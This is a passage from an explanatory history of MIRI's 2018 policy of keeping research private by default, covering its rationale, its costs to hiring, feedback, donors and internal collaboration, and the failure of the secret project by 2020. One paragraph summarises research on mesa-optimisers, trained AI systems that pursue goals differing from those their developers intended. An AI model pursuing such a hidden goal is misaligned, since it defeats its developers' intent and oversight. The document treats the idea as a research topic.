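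Donald Hobson, who also commented on LessWrong, suggested that some of those readers might not have entered the field yet. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years could learn to think along the right lines from its publications. He added that if formal papers took too long to write, dedicated readers would still read rough scraps.

Soares's next reason was focus. He thought MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers did not spend time on exposition or feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. For example, if a team spends a fifth of its time writing, stopping raises its research time from 80% to 100%, an increase of a quarter. This is worthwhile unless the team would have gained more from readers' comments and from what it learned by writing. Eighteen months earlier, in 2017, MIRI had written that the value of writing up results and of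 the finished papers would often outweigh the time spent.

Ben Pace found the argument about focus persuasive. On LessWrong he quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone for three years in his youth had taught him to trust his own questions over the consensus. Pace thought closed-by-default research was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field of alignment, but a sensible one for an institute whose only aim was research progress. Soares had described MIRI's aim in those terms. He believed that most work motivated by concern about AGI already went into outreach of some kind, and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the core problems.

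The other two reasons concern capability insights. MIRI thought it reasonable to worry that deconfusion might lead to such insights, and had found that its researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider that danger. Before the policy, they might assess a new idea's danger before telling even their own colleagues, but now they could discuss it internally and assess the danger only if somebody proposed a wider release. Soares thought this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although it contained no practical engineering.

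Outside accounts usually mention only the danger. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) explained the policy by MIRI's worry that open publication could help bring about an unchecked superintelligent machine. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose as preventing misuse of sensitive work or other risks from spreading it. Misuse is not among Soares's five reasons. Two of them involve fear of capability insights, but even there he is partly concerned with how fast his colleagues can think. Overall, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

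MIRI could delay even work that it did not describe as risky. While working on the new programme, Soares solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds. The problem came from the public Agent Foundations programme. He wrote that a paper would be out soon "or, at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time on papers.

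Still, the common account is incomplete rather than wrong. In 2017 MIRI put the risk of shortening timelines first when it explained why the new research would stay private, and the full version of Soares's case discusses capability hazards at length. Haste and focus are reasons to stop writing papers, but they don't explain keeping material such as notes and code from outsiders when releasing it would take almost no effort. MIRI's reason for doing that was mainly the possible effect on capabilities.

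Soares wrote that MIRI would have adopted the policy years earlier if not for its drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial and to affect hiring, feedback and fundraising, among other things. By 2018, funding had become less of a constraint. MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018, and it expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

### Safe and unsafe kinds of insight

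Soares used the comparison between interval arithmetic and probability theory to explain the possible effect on capabilities. When a computer takes a square root by ordinary arithmetic, it accepts one number and returns one number, which may be slightly off. In interval arithmetic, it accepts a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer. For example, if a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.974 and 2.025. The program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value cannot fall outside them. It has to calculate two square roots instead of one, which makes it slower.

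Some alignment results might tell developers how to make a system trustworthy without giving them a new way to make it powerful. Soares thought MIRI should spread such results as widely as possible, particularly once they were easy to explain, so that the people building AI would adopt them.

Probability theory was his example of an insight with less predictable effects. Today a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, yet the people who developed machine learning relied on it. A typical classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and training reduces the quantity

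−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this measure of error falls from about 0.69 to 0.11. Somebody had to know probability theory to see that this was a good thing to minimise, and no early student of games of chance could have foreseen the use. A successful theory of optimisation might similarly open up new directions in capabilities research, and Soares thought it much less clear that publishing a result of this sort would do good.

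MIRI did not think anyone could reliably sort its insights into these two kinds in advance. The danger depends on what other people will build on an idea five or ten years later, so researchers would have to predict discoveries that nobody has yet made. Soares expected most of the research's benefits to come from cases in which it succeeded, and he thought it quite plausible that the same success would help capabilities.

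The new directions were probably more likely than MIRI's earlier work to speed up AI capabilities. If MIRI found an optimisation method as widely applicable as gradient descent, other people could make it faster even if MIRI had no interest in doing so. In that way, the method would be more like probability theory than interval arithmetic. Soares did not expect this soon, and said that MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats in the near future. The work could still be risky, because ideas that are useless to engineers now may become important to them later.

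But the comparison shows only that harmful spillovers are possible. Soares did not estimate how many of MIRI's results would resemble probability theory, and he gave no example of alignment theory having already led to a capability insight. By his own account, machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, another of MIRI's theories. Neither theory was old enough by 2018 to show what would happen over ten years, but this lack of use was the most direct evidence available, and it suggested that publishing such work was harmless.

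The example's timescale is also a problem. Mathematicians laid the foundations of probability theory in the seventeenth century, about 300 years before anyone trained a neural network to recognise photographs. A spillover that slow would hardly affect a race to AGI. Ideas spread faster now, and MIRI was working much closer to the practical field than those mathematicians, so its research could affect capabilities after a far shorter delay. Anyone deciding whether to publish would need to know how much shorter.

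### Whether public research makes researchers censor themselves

Another reason concerned the researchers' own thinking. Soares wrote that many of his colleagues knew deconfusion could lead to capability insights, so they flinched away from ideas whose implications they had not yet examined. They usually had not examined them, because doing so took effort. He thought the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. A researcher who accepts only ideas that are certainly safe to publish also excludes those that are probably safe.

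Soares offered as evidence reports from MIRI's researchers, including himself. The institute had set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that no idea would leave except perhaps "after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support". Participants reported that they thought more freely and their brainstorming went further. They had many chances to notice such an effect, because MIRI ran many internal research retreats in 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

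This is weak evidence for a policy covering most of an institute's work. Soares reported no count of the ideas from closed and open sessions, no comparison group, and no later check on whether the extra ideas were good. The participants knew what the closed rooms were for. Retreats also differ from ordinary work in ways other than secrecy, and in 2020 MIRI attributed much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and limited length.

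Even if closed rooms do help, the reports can't show that fear of capability insights was the obstacle. Soares also said the rooms freed people from thinking about how their work would look to others. A mathematician embarrassed by a half-finished idea would feel the same relief, even if the idea could never affect AI. MIRI could have separated the two effects by comparing closed sessions on risky topics with those on plainly harmless ones. If fear of capability insights was the main obstacle, secrecy should have helped much more with the risky topics.

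MIRI's culture may also have caused some of the inhibition. Soares mentioned that the institute encouraged a conservative "security mindset", in which people assume an idea is dangerous until they have reason to think otherwise. Researchers trained in that habit will hesitate more than most, so the reports are better evidence about MIRI's staff than about alignment researchers in general.

This part of the argument surprised Pace most, and he asked other LessWrong readers whether it matched their experience. David Manheim replied that it very much did. People who work on biosecurity avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats, because the discussion might lead bad actors to look into them, and he thought that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside. His comment shows that people outside MIRI face the difficulty too. However, he was describing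 restraint in what people say, whereas Soares claimed that the restraint also limits the ideas people let themselves have. A nondisclosure policy also leaves Manheim's problem largely unsolved, since MIRI's staff would still have to watch what they said to everyone outside the institute.

A less restrictive rule might have given the researchers the same freedom. They needed to know that an idea they shared with a colleague would not be published before anyone had checked it. Reviewing every result privately, then publishing it unless the reviewers objected, would also have assured them of this. The argument about self-censorship therefore supports keeping research private at first, but not necessarily keeping results private by default after that. To justify that default, MIRI had to rely on its claim that reviewers could not recognise the dangerous results.

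### When to release a result

If it takes five or ten years to learn where an insight leads, reviewers cannot establish much sooner that it is harmless. Soares accepted that the delays might be very long. For example, a result that MIRI found in 2018 and held for ten years would be available to other researchers for seven years before AGI if AGI arrived in 2035, but would come out too late if AGI arrived in 2027. Soares knew that a later release leaves others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort finding it independently. He did not say how MIRI should weigh these losses against the benefit of a better-informed decision.

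One commenter, writing as TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do. TurnTrout thought it would be frustrating to spend it duplicating insights that MIRI had reached privately, although the policy might still be beneficial. John Maxwell saw some value in having several independent teams. He pointed to a NASA practice in which three groups write the same software separately and the final system takes a majority vote, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. Independent AI safety teams might catch one another's errors in the same way, but only if someone eventually compares their work, and MIRI had set no date for that.

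Soares wanted to keep open the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good. In December 2017, MIRI had described a similar but more demanding standard when it listed what an AGI project would need before it could be trusted to succeed. The conditions included the ability to keep research closed, trustworthy leadership and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of them, so it would have had nobody to share with if it had applied the same standard to recipients.

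The decision is harder because the arguments from haste and from capability hazards are strongest under different AGI timelines. If AGI is near, MIRI has good reason to hurry, but, as Soares acknowledged, new theory has little time to influence capabilities. He wrote that most of the value of MIRI's work would then come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Other organisations were building those systems, so MIRI would have to share the relevant results with them quickly. If AGI is decades away, harmful spillovers have time to develop, but outside researchers also have more time to help. Soares's reasoning implies that MIRI should release more as AGI comes to seem nearer, but he did not propose this.

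A commenter called rk suggested dividing the research instead. Researchers could share fundamental insights cautiously, in case AGI requires them and sharing them speeds up its creation. They could still publish work on aligning systems built with existing methods, in case those methods are enough to reach AGI, a possibility the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took seriously. The default would then depend on what a result could be used for. Individual results would still be hard to judge, but MIRI could publish work that was useful mainly for making existing systems safer.

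The speed of takeoff plays surprisingly little part in Soares's case. He argued mainly that insights have unpredictable consequences and that AGI could be catastrophic if nobody understood it. Both claims could be true whether takeoff is gradual or fast. But they do not establish how much harm a single disclosure would do, which depends heavily on takeoff speed.

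## What the policy cost in hiring, feedback, funding and trust

When Soares announced the policy, he listed five ways it would make MIRI's work harder. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, partly because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere. Visitors and remote colleagues would give it less useful feedback. Donors would struggle to tell whether the work was worth supporting. Secrecy would also add social and logistical burdens.

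Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment. He was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers, because he thought they gained little from MIRI's half-formed ideas. He expected MIRI to bear the full effect of the other three drawbacks.

Nobody can say exactly how much of what followed was due to the policy, because MIRI changed its research, size and the kind of people it hired at about the same time, and had been keeping some work private since 2017. But each prediction can be compared with what happened up to 2020.

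### Hiring for work that candidates could not see

MIRI set out to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. In its November 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) still called this "doable (though ambitious)". When it reviewed the year, MIRI named three recruits, Edward Kmett, Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor. It now thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019, short of its goal, although nine or ten still seemed possible. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) told donors that their support had helped it double its research team in two years. The number of hires can't be worked out from that alone, because it also depends on the team's starting size and how many people left.

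A shortfall would be weak evidence against the policy, because the goal was ambitious from the start. Interest in MIRI was growing before the November announcement. Its 2018 summer programme for aspiring AI safety researchers attracted more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. But this increase isn't evidence of how people reacted to the announcement, which came after they had applied.

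MIRI spent more time and money on meeting potential recruits. In 2018 it ran eight workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. An organiser later said that about 15 people attended each workshop, which would make roughly 120 in total. The workshops were also meant to steer people towards other AI safety groups, and several participants joined such groups.

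MIRI also hosted nine research interns that year for about two and a half months each, at a total cost of about $170,000, or roughly $19,000 per intern. It was interested in hiring three of them and made formal offers to two. Internships partly replaced the open collaborations Soares expected to lose, because both sides could find out in private whether they worked well together. But exchanging comments on a published draft is a much cheaper way to find out.

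Candidates had to decide whether to change careers for research they couldn't read. As a rough guide, Soares wrote that anybody who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. This helped people judge whether they shared MIRI's taste in problems, but not whether the new approach was likely to work, which a software engineer with other good offers would most want to know. Recruits also had to live in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting.

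Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who did most of the technical interviewing for engineering jobs, took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019. He warned that he could not answer many questions about his own technical research because it was not public. Shlegeris spent roughly half his time on technical work and half on recruitment or outreach. So MIRI was making up for the policy's harm to recruitment partly with researchers' time, which the policy was supposed to save. Like any fast-growing institute, though, MIRI would have needed some recruiters even without the policy.

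Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop*, shared in MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), describes his unsuccessful application to MIRI in detail. He describes himself as a former postdoctoral researcher who had mostly worked on logic and automata theory. He had skimmed many of MIRI's articles but hadn't found enough detail to imagine how to start implementing anything in them. After he took an online quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, MIRI invited him to a workshop in California and paid him to spend two days on a programming problem. At that stage he still didn't know why his application interested MIRI or what he would do there.

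The workshop did not help much. Milchior found most of the talks on AI risk too general to say anything concrete about without seeing how somebody would try to implement the ideas. A MIRI staff member told him his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. A few days after the workshop, MIRI turned him down.

Milchior's experience shows that a candidate could go through almost the whole hiring process without learning what the job was. Milchior wanted to work at MIRI but was turned down, so the case isn't evidence that secrecy lost MIRI a recruit. The recruiter replied that Milchior had misinterpreted several remarks. Before the workshop, the recruiter had guessed that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, and the workshop confirmed it. If secrecy put people off, most of them probably never applied, so nobody can count them.

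### Recruits who kept working in public

When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI, he announced that his research would remain public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception to its policy. He had interned at MIRI in 2018 and then with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. He thought it important to collaborate with both AI safety researchers and the wider machine learning field, and expected to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several other institutions. He would still review his results for possible harm, but would try to publish anything he did not believe posed a meaningful risk.

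Hubinger reversed MIRI's default by choosing to release a result unless he saw a specific danger. Soares had said that when MIRI released a result, it would usually be because it expected a specific safety benefit. Comparing the two rules, both in use at MIRI, might have shown how much secrecy helped, but Hubinger worked on different problems from most of his colleagues, so a difference in their progress would have been hard to interpret.

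A commenter on Hubinger's announcement read the policy as much less strict than its wording suggests. The commenter wrote that a research programme should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be. On this reading, the policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide early about publishing, not to overrule them once they had thought about it. The commenter also worried that machine learning researchers have so many incentives to publish that they may call a result obviously safe too quickly, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the people who produced the result.

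Kmett, the best-known of the three 2018 recruits, also did much of his work outside the secret projects. In a reply to Milchior, he wrote that some of what he wanted to do "doesn't seem to work behind closed doors", because he needed far more outside feedback. He sometimes helped with a private project when it was close to his expertise, and suggested software libraries and people who might be useful. After about 16 months, he was very happy with the arrangement and the freedom Soares gave him.

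These exceptions reduced the harm the policy did to recruitment. Hubinger never said he would have refused a secret job, but he cared enough about open research to settle the question of publishing before he started. The exceptions also make MIRI's hiring figures harder to interpret, because some of the people it attracted had not agreed to do mainly secret work.

### What outsiders could still read and correct

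MIRI went on publishing research under its older programme. Besides *Embedded Agency*, its best-received work from this period was probably *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. The paper describes how a system trained to do well on some measure may itself search for good options, which would make it a "mesa-optimiser". Such a system may judge those options by a different goal from the one its developers used in training. Soares had described this danger with his example of evolution and birth control, but outsiders helped to write the 2019 analysis and anyone could criticise it.

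Readers also caught mistakes in other people's summaries. One reviewer who thought the paper excellent described a mesa-optimiser as a "sub-agent" of another optimiser. A reader replied that this was a poor description, because a mesa-optimiser is just a trained model that carries out a search. Nobody outside MIRI could offer small corrections like this on its secret optimisation research, although one of MIRI's aims was to clear up confusion about the word "optimisation".

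The policy also weakened a check that MIRI had placed on itself, which was to compare predictions of its research progress with its published results. In the comparison for 2018, three of five categories scored lower than Garrabrant had predicted, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. Decision theory got 2 instead of 3, work on how an agent can model a world that contains it got 1 instead of 3, and work on how an agent can trust its successors or helpers got 1 instead of 2. The other two categories got 2, as predicted.

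Outsiders could not tell whether a low score on these predictions meant that the research had gone badly or that MIRI had moved its effort elsewhere. MIRI explained that more of its research had turned out to be private than Garrabrant had expected, and that the scores did not represent its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose in 2019. It continued to publish general impressions, but readers had no way to check its statement in the same review that the new research had made steady and significant progress, in line with high expectations but much more slowly than MIRI would have liked.

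The policy doesn't account for all of the missing peer review, because MIRI had already given academic publication a low priority. Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was that its authors were slightly less confused. Such a result usually sounds obvious once someone states it clearly, so it is hard to present as impressive. He apologised for how poorly the papers he had written for academic publication explained what he had been confused about. In 2017 MIRI had already cited posts on its own research forum among its main achievements of the year. Soares's promised paper on the tiling agents problem was still unpublished at the end of 2019, more than a year after he mentioned it.

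Isolation also affected MIRI's public work. In 2019 two academic philosophers separately criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of rational choice. A reviewer sympathetic to MIRI thought most of their objections failed, but was persuaded that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were arguing against. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had worsened this isolation. In its defence, MIRI pointed out that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted one of its decision theory papers. MIRI could receive both the criticism and the acceptance only because it had published the theory.

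Ben Pace, who had defended the policy when it was announced, doubted that MIRI had lost much feedback on its other research. In his view, most academics and companies took no interest in that research, and outsiders had hardly checked it even when all of it was public. Almost nobody read or built on a set of formal papers that MIRI had produced for a conference in Puerto Rico. Pace was sad that the few people who did engage seriously, including Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, couldn't comment on the new work. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said that they did not see why MIRI's approach would succeed, and he thought it unlikely that they would have gone on to prove that it would fail.

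Pace was probably right that there was little feedback to lose, but even a small chance of a decisive objection can be valuable. Suppose MIRI spends $3 million a year on a project that cannot work, and showing it to a few outside experts gives a one in ten chance of finding this out a year earlier. That chance is worth $300,000, far more than consulting the experts would cost, and researchers' time is harder to replace than money. Showing the work to a few experts is also much less risky than publishing it. Breit's committee shared sensitive fission papers this way in 1940. MIRI left open the possibility of sharing findings with trusted groups, but its announcement set up no arrangement for doing so.

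Soares admitted that the policy would hurt MIRI's collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this a real drawback. He suggested that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI. Pace believed that MIRI's core staff still talked to people such as Christiano about as much as before, which had never been very much. He was open to hearing from researchers elsewhere who felt they had lost something, but they would have had trouble knowing what they were missing.

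### Donors who could not inspect the research

Donors were the most directly affected by not being able to see the work. A writer using the name Larks published a yearly review comparing AI safety charities' output with their budgets. In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a handful of exceptions.

Larks did not want donors to pressure anyone into revealing dangerous results to get funding. But donors who support anyone claiming to have important secrets will eventually support a charlatan. MIRI might also have been silent because it had failed to produce anything publishable, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Larks also said that an organisation might be hiding wrongdoing, but did not claim that MIRI was. A year later, Larks added that an intelligent team can spend years in isolation on something pointless.

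Larks had given to MIRI consistently for many years but decided against it in 2018 because of the lack of disclosure, and also because MIRI had a large budget and reserves. Donors might still fund secret research if the researchers' moral character were beyond doubt, but Larks did not think MIRI met that standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Larks gave that year to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead.

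Larks's opinion had hardly changed by the end of 2019, and it was reaching a wide audience. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, referred readers interested in AI safety to the comparison and told those in a hurry to search the page for its conclusions.

Pace replied that he had never relied on outsiders to check MIRI's technical work. He had supported the institute because he found its general reasoning about AI sensible, and he expected its leaders to make good decisions on matters he understood less well. He also doubted that secrecy was a cover for failure. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction, a result it was proud of, so it was cautious before it could have needed an excuse. This is decent evidence that the motive was sincere, but not that the secret research was any good.

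He was amused that Larks worried in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research and in the next that it was hiding its best. But both worries were reasonable, because outsiders couldn't tell which was true. Donors were wasting their money if the secret research was poor. If it was good, other researchers were missing it, and the field looked less productive to potential recruits.

Pace also had reservations about the secrecy, which he thought was unhelpful for recruitment and bad for public discussion. He wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. MIRI's annual reports were one of his main sources of information about its work. Without them, he would have feared hearing after five years that the staff had increasingly come to think the research was doomed. MIRI did report the project's failure in 2020, about a year after this exchange.

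A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested the simpler test of judging an organisation by its public output, whether or not it also had private output. On this view, secret research is like administrative overhead. Donors would rather not pay for it, but they should care about the total they get for their money. The test is fair to donors and doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret. It reflected poorly on MIRI, however, because MIRI's spending was rising while a growing share of its research was private.

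MIRI's income fell in 2018, but the figures don't show that decisions like Larks's caused the fall. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million that year, 12% less than in 2017, from 16% fewer contributors and with 27% fewer new donors. It had raised about $4.3 million of this by 25 November, three days after Soares's post. Gifts of cryptocurrency fell by $1.2 million after an exceptional year, but total income fell by only about $0.7 million, so other income must have risen by roughly $0.5 million. The fundraiser that followed the announcement raised $951,000, which passed its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million.

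MIRI's spending then rose to $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019, and it planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020. At the end of 2019 it had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for 1.4 years at the planned rate. Soares had predicted that funding would be harder to attract, and it may have been, but MIRI still grew.

This was possible partly because a few large donors supplied so much of the money. In 2018 an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.02 million and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, gave $1.4 million. Together they provided nearly half of MIRI's income. An institute in this position can lose many small donors without cutting its budget, as long as it keeps the confidence of the large ones.

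Open Philanthropy's confidence also depended on research that MIRI had published. According to *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 after a rather equivocal review with many criticisms. Daniel Dewey, who led its grant-making on technical AI safety, later estimated a roughly 10% chance that MIRI's older line of research would be very helpful. Open Philanthropy still awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, largely because logical induction had impressed one reviewer. The $1.25 million it gave MIRI in general support in 2018 was exactly a third of that sum, so it was presumably an instalment agreed before the policy existed.

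Open Philanthropy's further grants in 2019 and 2020 are better evidence that the policy didn't drive away MIRI's most important institutional supporter. But donors can keep giving because of old results, trust in the staff or hope that an unusual approach will pay off. Steady funding shows that enough donors still believed in MIRI, but it doesn't show that the secret research was going well, since the money kept coming while the main project was heading for failure. It is also unclear how long MIRI could have kept raising money on the reputation of logical induction, a result from 2016, if it had nothing comparable to show.

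### Secrecy between colleagues

Soares named the internal costs but said little else about them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, described one in 2021. She wrote that MIRI told researchers in 2017 not to ask about each other's projects.

Taylor's account seems to conflict with Soares's argument that the policy helped researchers share ideas freely inside MIRI. If colleagues could not ask about each other's work, many ideas would never have reached the people who might improve them. But Taylor was describing the year before the formal policy, and MIRI may have relaxed the rule by the time Soares wrote. Both could also have been right about the same period, because Soares's evidence came mostly from closed retreats and rooms, where people could have talked freely while knowing little about projects they weren't part of.

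Restricting discussion between colleagues can hurt research even in a small institute. If MIRI split ten researchers into two teams of five that didn't talk to each other, only 20 of the 45 possible pairs could discuss their work. Two people might then solve the same problem separately, or someone who could spot an error might never hear about the work. MIRI had already given up most outside criticism of this research, so it needed more criticism from its own staff.

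Taylor also connected the environment at MIRI with mental health problems, though Scott Alexander disputed her account of the causes. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, and personal accounts can't separate the effect of secrecy from everything else in people's lives. Her report about the rule on asking questions can be accurate even if she is wrong about the causes.

The kind of restriction between colleagues that Taylor described is normal in classified government work, where even people with a security clearance see only what they need for their jobs. But governments usually combine such restrictions with formal procedures and inspectors who are allowed to see the work. Soares mentioned no equivalent in his announcement. Someone who was free to read everything at MIRI could have noticed duplicated work and given donors the kind of assurance that Larks wanted.

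A member of the LessWrong team made the comparison with government secrecy for a different reason. In a comment on Hubinger's announcement, they quoted their recent advice to a friend looking for a job in AI alignment not to accept secrets lightly. In the commenter's view, government officials with security clearances and MIRI's staff were both so afraid of letting something slip that talking to outsiders became too much effort, and they could not always give the true reasons for their beliefs. The commenter concluded that people who took such jobs would find it hard to take part in public debate, but not that nobody should take them.

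Keeping results secret can also limit discussion of other subjects, an effect that is easy to overlook. A researcher may stop discussing timelines, research priorities or another group's proposal if an honest answer would draw on private work. MIRI's staff had some of the most unusual views in the field, and other people needed to hear their reasons to judge those views. Pace worried more broadly that everyone working on existential risk had noticed the good reasons for secrecy but had no plan for keeping public discussion going once they stopped saying what they thought.

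## The research fails and participants reassess the secrecy, 2020 to 2024

In December 2020, two years after announcing the policy, Soares wrote in MIRI's yearly update that the institute's main secret project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had still called its progress steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

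### What MIRI gave up and what it kept

Soares said he didn't know whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. The work could have been too slow even if its ideas were sound.

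MIRI cut the project back but did not close it. Some of the staff left for other jobs, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to different experiments. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. In 2023 someone who worked with MIRI wrote on LessWrong that three full-time staff were still pursuing a branch of the 2017 research.

MIRI named two results from its other research as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

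In the update, Soares repeated the aim of finding an alternative to gradient descent, but he did not say which methods the team had tried, what its experiments had found or where the approach had failed. An idea that doesn't work is unlikely to help anyone build AGI, so the failure weakened the case for keeping the details secret. But some of the staff were still trying to make the ideas work, so the original worry still applied. The secrecy also hinders anyone else looking for an alternative to gradient descent, because they can't find out which methods MIRI has already tried.

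When the pandemic began in March 2020, many MIRI researchers moved to shared houses in fairly rural areas. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from the 2017 research. MIRI had not relaxed its secrecy, so if the reports are right, some of the earlier delay came from how its staff worked together day to day.

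During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, a "research push of 2020/2021" was "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The dates fit both the end of the 2017 programme and whatever MIRI tried next, so the employee could have meant either.

### A team inside one information bubble

From September 2022 to September 2023, Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team began with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and later added three others. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. In this written dialogue, two members of the LessWrong forum questioned Kwa, and several of his teammates joined in.

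The original aim was to understand what Soares called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. The team gradually moved towards more basic questions about how an idealised agent pursues goals. It usually examined a problem for a few days or months, decided that it was either intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the results, and went part-time in March 2023 when he realised that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on.

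Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team, because he thought they were close to capability insights. As Kwa understood his reasoning, good researchers could do well without these ideas, and the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Members needed Soares's approval to share the ideas he did tell them with anyone outside the team, but they could share their own ideas as they saw fit.

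The purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost anything the team produced might owe something to him. Before sharing an insight, members would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it drew on and where those had come from. Kwa thought this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. He said he was leaving things out even in the dialogue because he wasn't sure what Soares would accept.

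Soares later corrected part of this account. He said his agreement about sharing information was with Hebbar, and that the others were to rely on Hebbar's judgement, not his, about what to keep private. He had tried to tell the whole team this on various occasions, perhaps without success. Kwa, who had written that keeping Soares's ideas private was a precondition of working with him, amended this to say that Soares had demanded it only in a couple of cases and that otherwise the team preferred to ask him. The misunderstanding probably made the rule more restrictive than anyone intended, because Hebbar worked on the team and could have cleared an idea quickly, whereas Soares met the team only one week in six.

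Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had interviewed many of MIRI's engineering candidates in 2019. According to Kwa, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems with the research, and with the team's account of how it would help, that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. Kwa had joined partly because he hoped Soares understood dangers everyone else was neglecting. But the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was already thinking about them, so there was less reason to keep them secret.

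Some of Kwa's teammates disagreed with him. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but he found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had never learned more in a six-month period. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around June and did not think he lacked a concrete problem. Barnett, whose view was somewhere between Kwa's and Gillen's, was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at seeing why alignment proposals would fail.

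As an example of what the team learned, Gillen described trying to make a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The agent could replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed version and leave its goal intact. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix this, the agent had to predict its own future planning, which is one of the problems that had led MIRI to logical induction years before. Gillen said the exercise gave him more respect for that work but produced no insight that was new to other people, and it would have been safe to discuss with almost anyone.

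### Kwa's estimate of the danger

Kwa said the rules came from a fear that if the team talked to other alignment researchers, Soares's way of thinking might spread through that community and reach OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities work. By September 2023 he thought the team had never had enough evidence for this and should have shared more. A reader called the belief extraordinary and asked what the evidence had been.

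Kwa replied with rough numbers. He put the chance that the mindset would help capabilities at 15%. If it would, he thought there was a 15% chance of its spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people but published nothing. Multiplying gives the chance that both things happen:

0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% if the team is careful

0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5% if it talks widely

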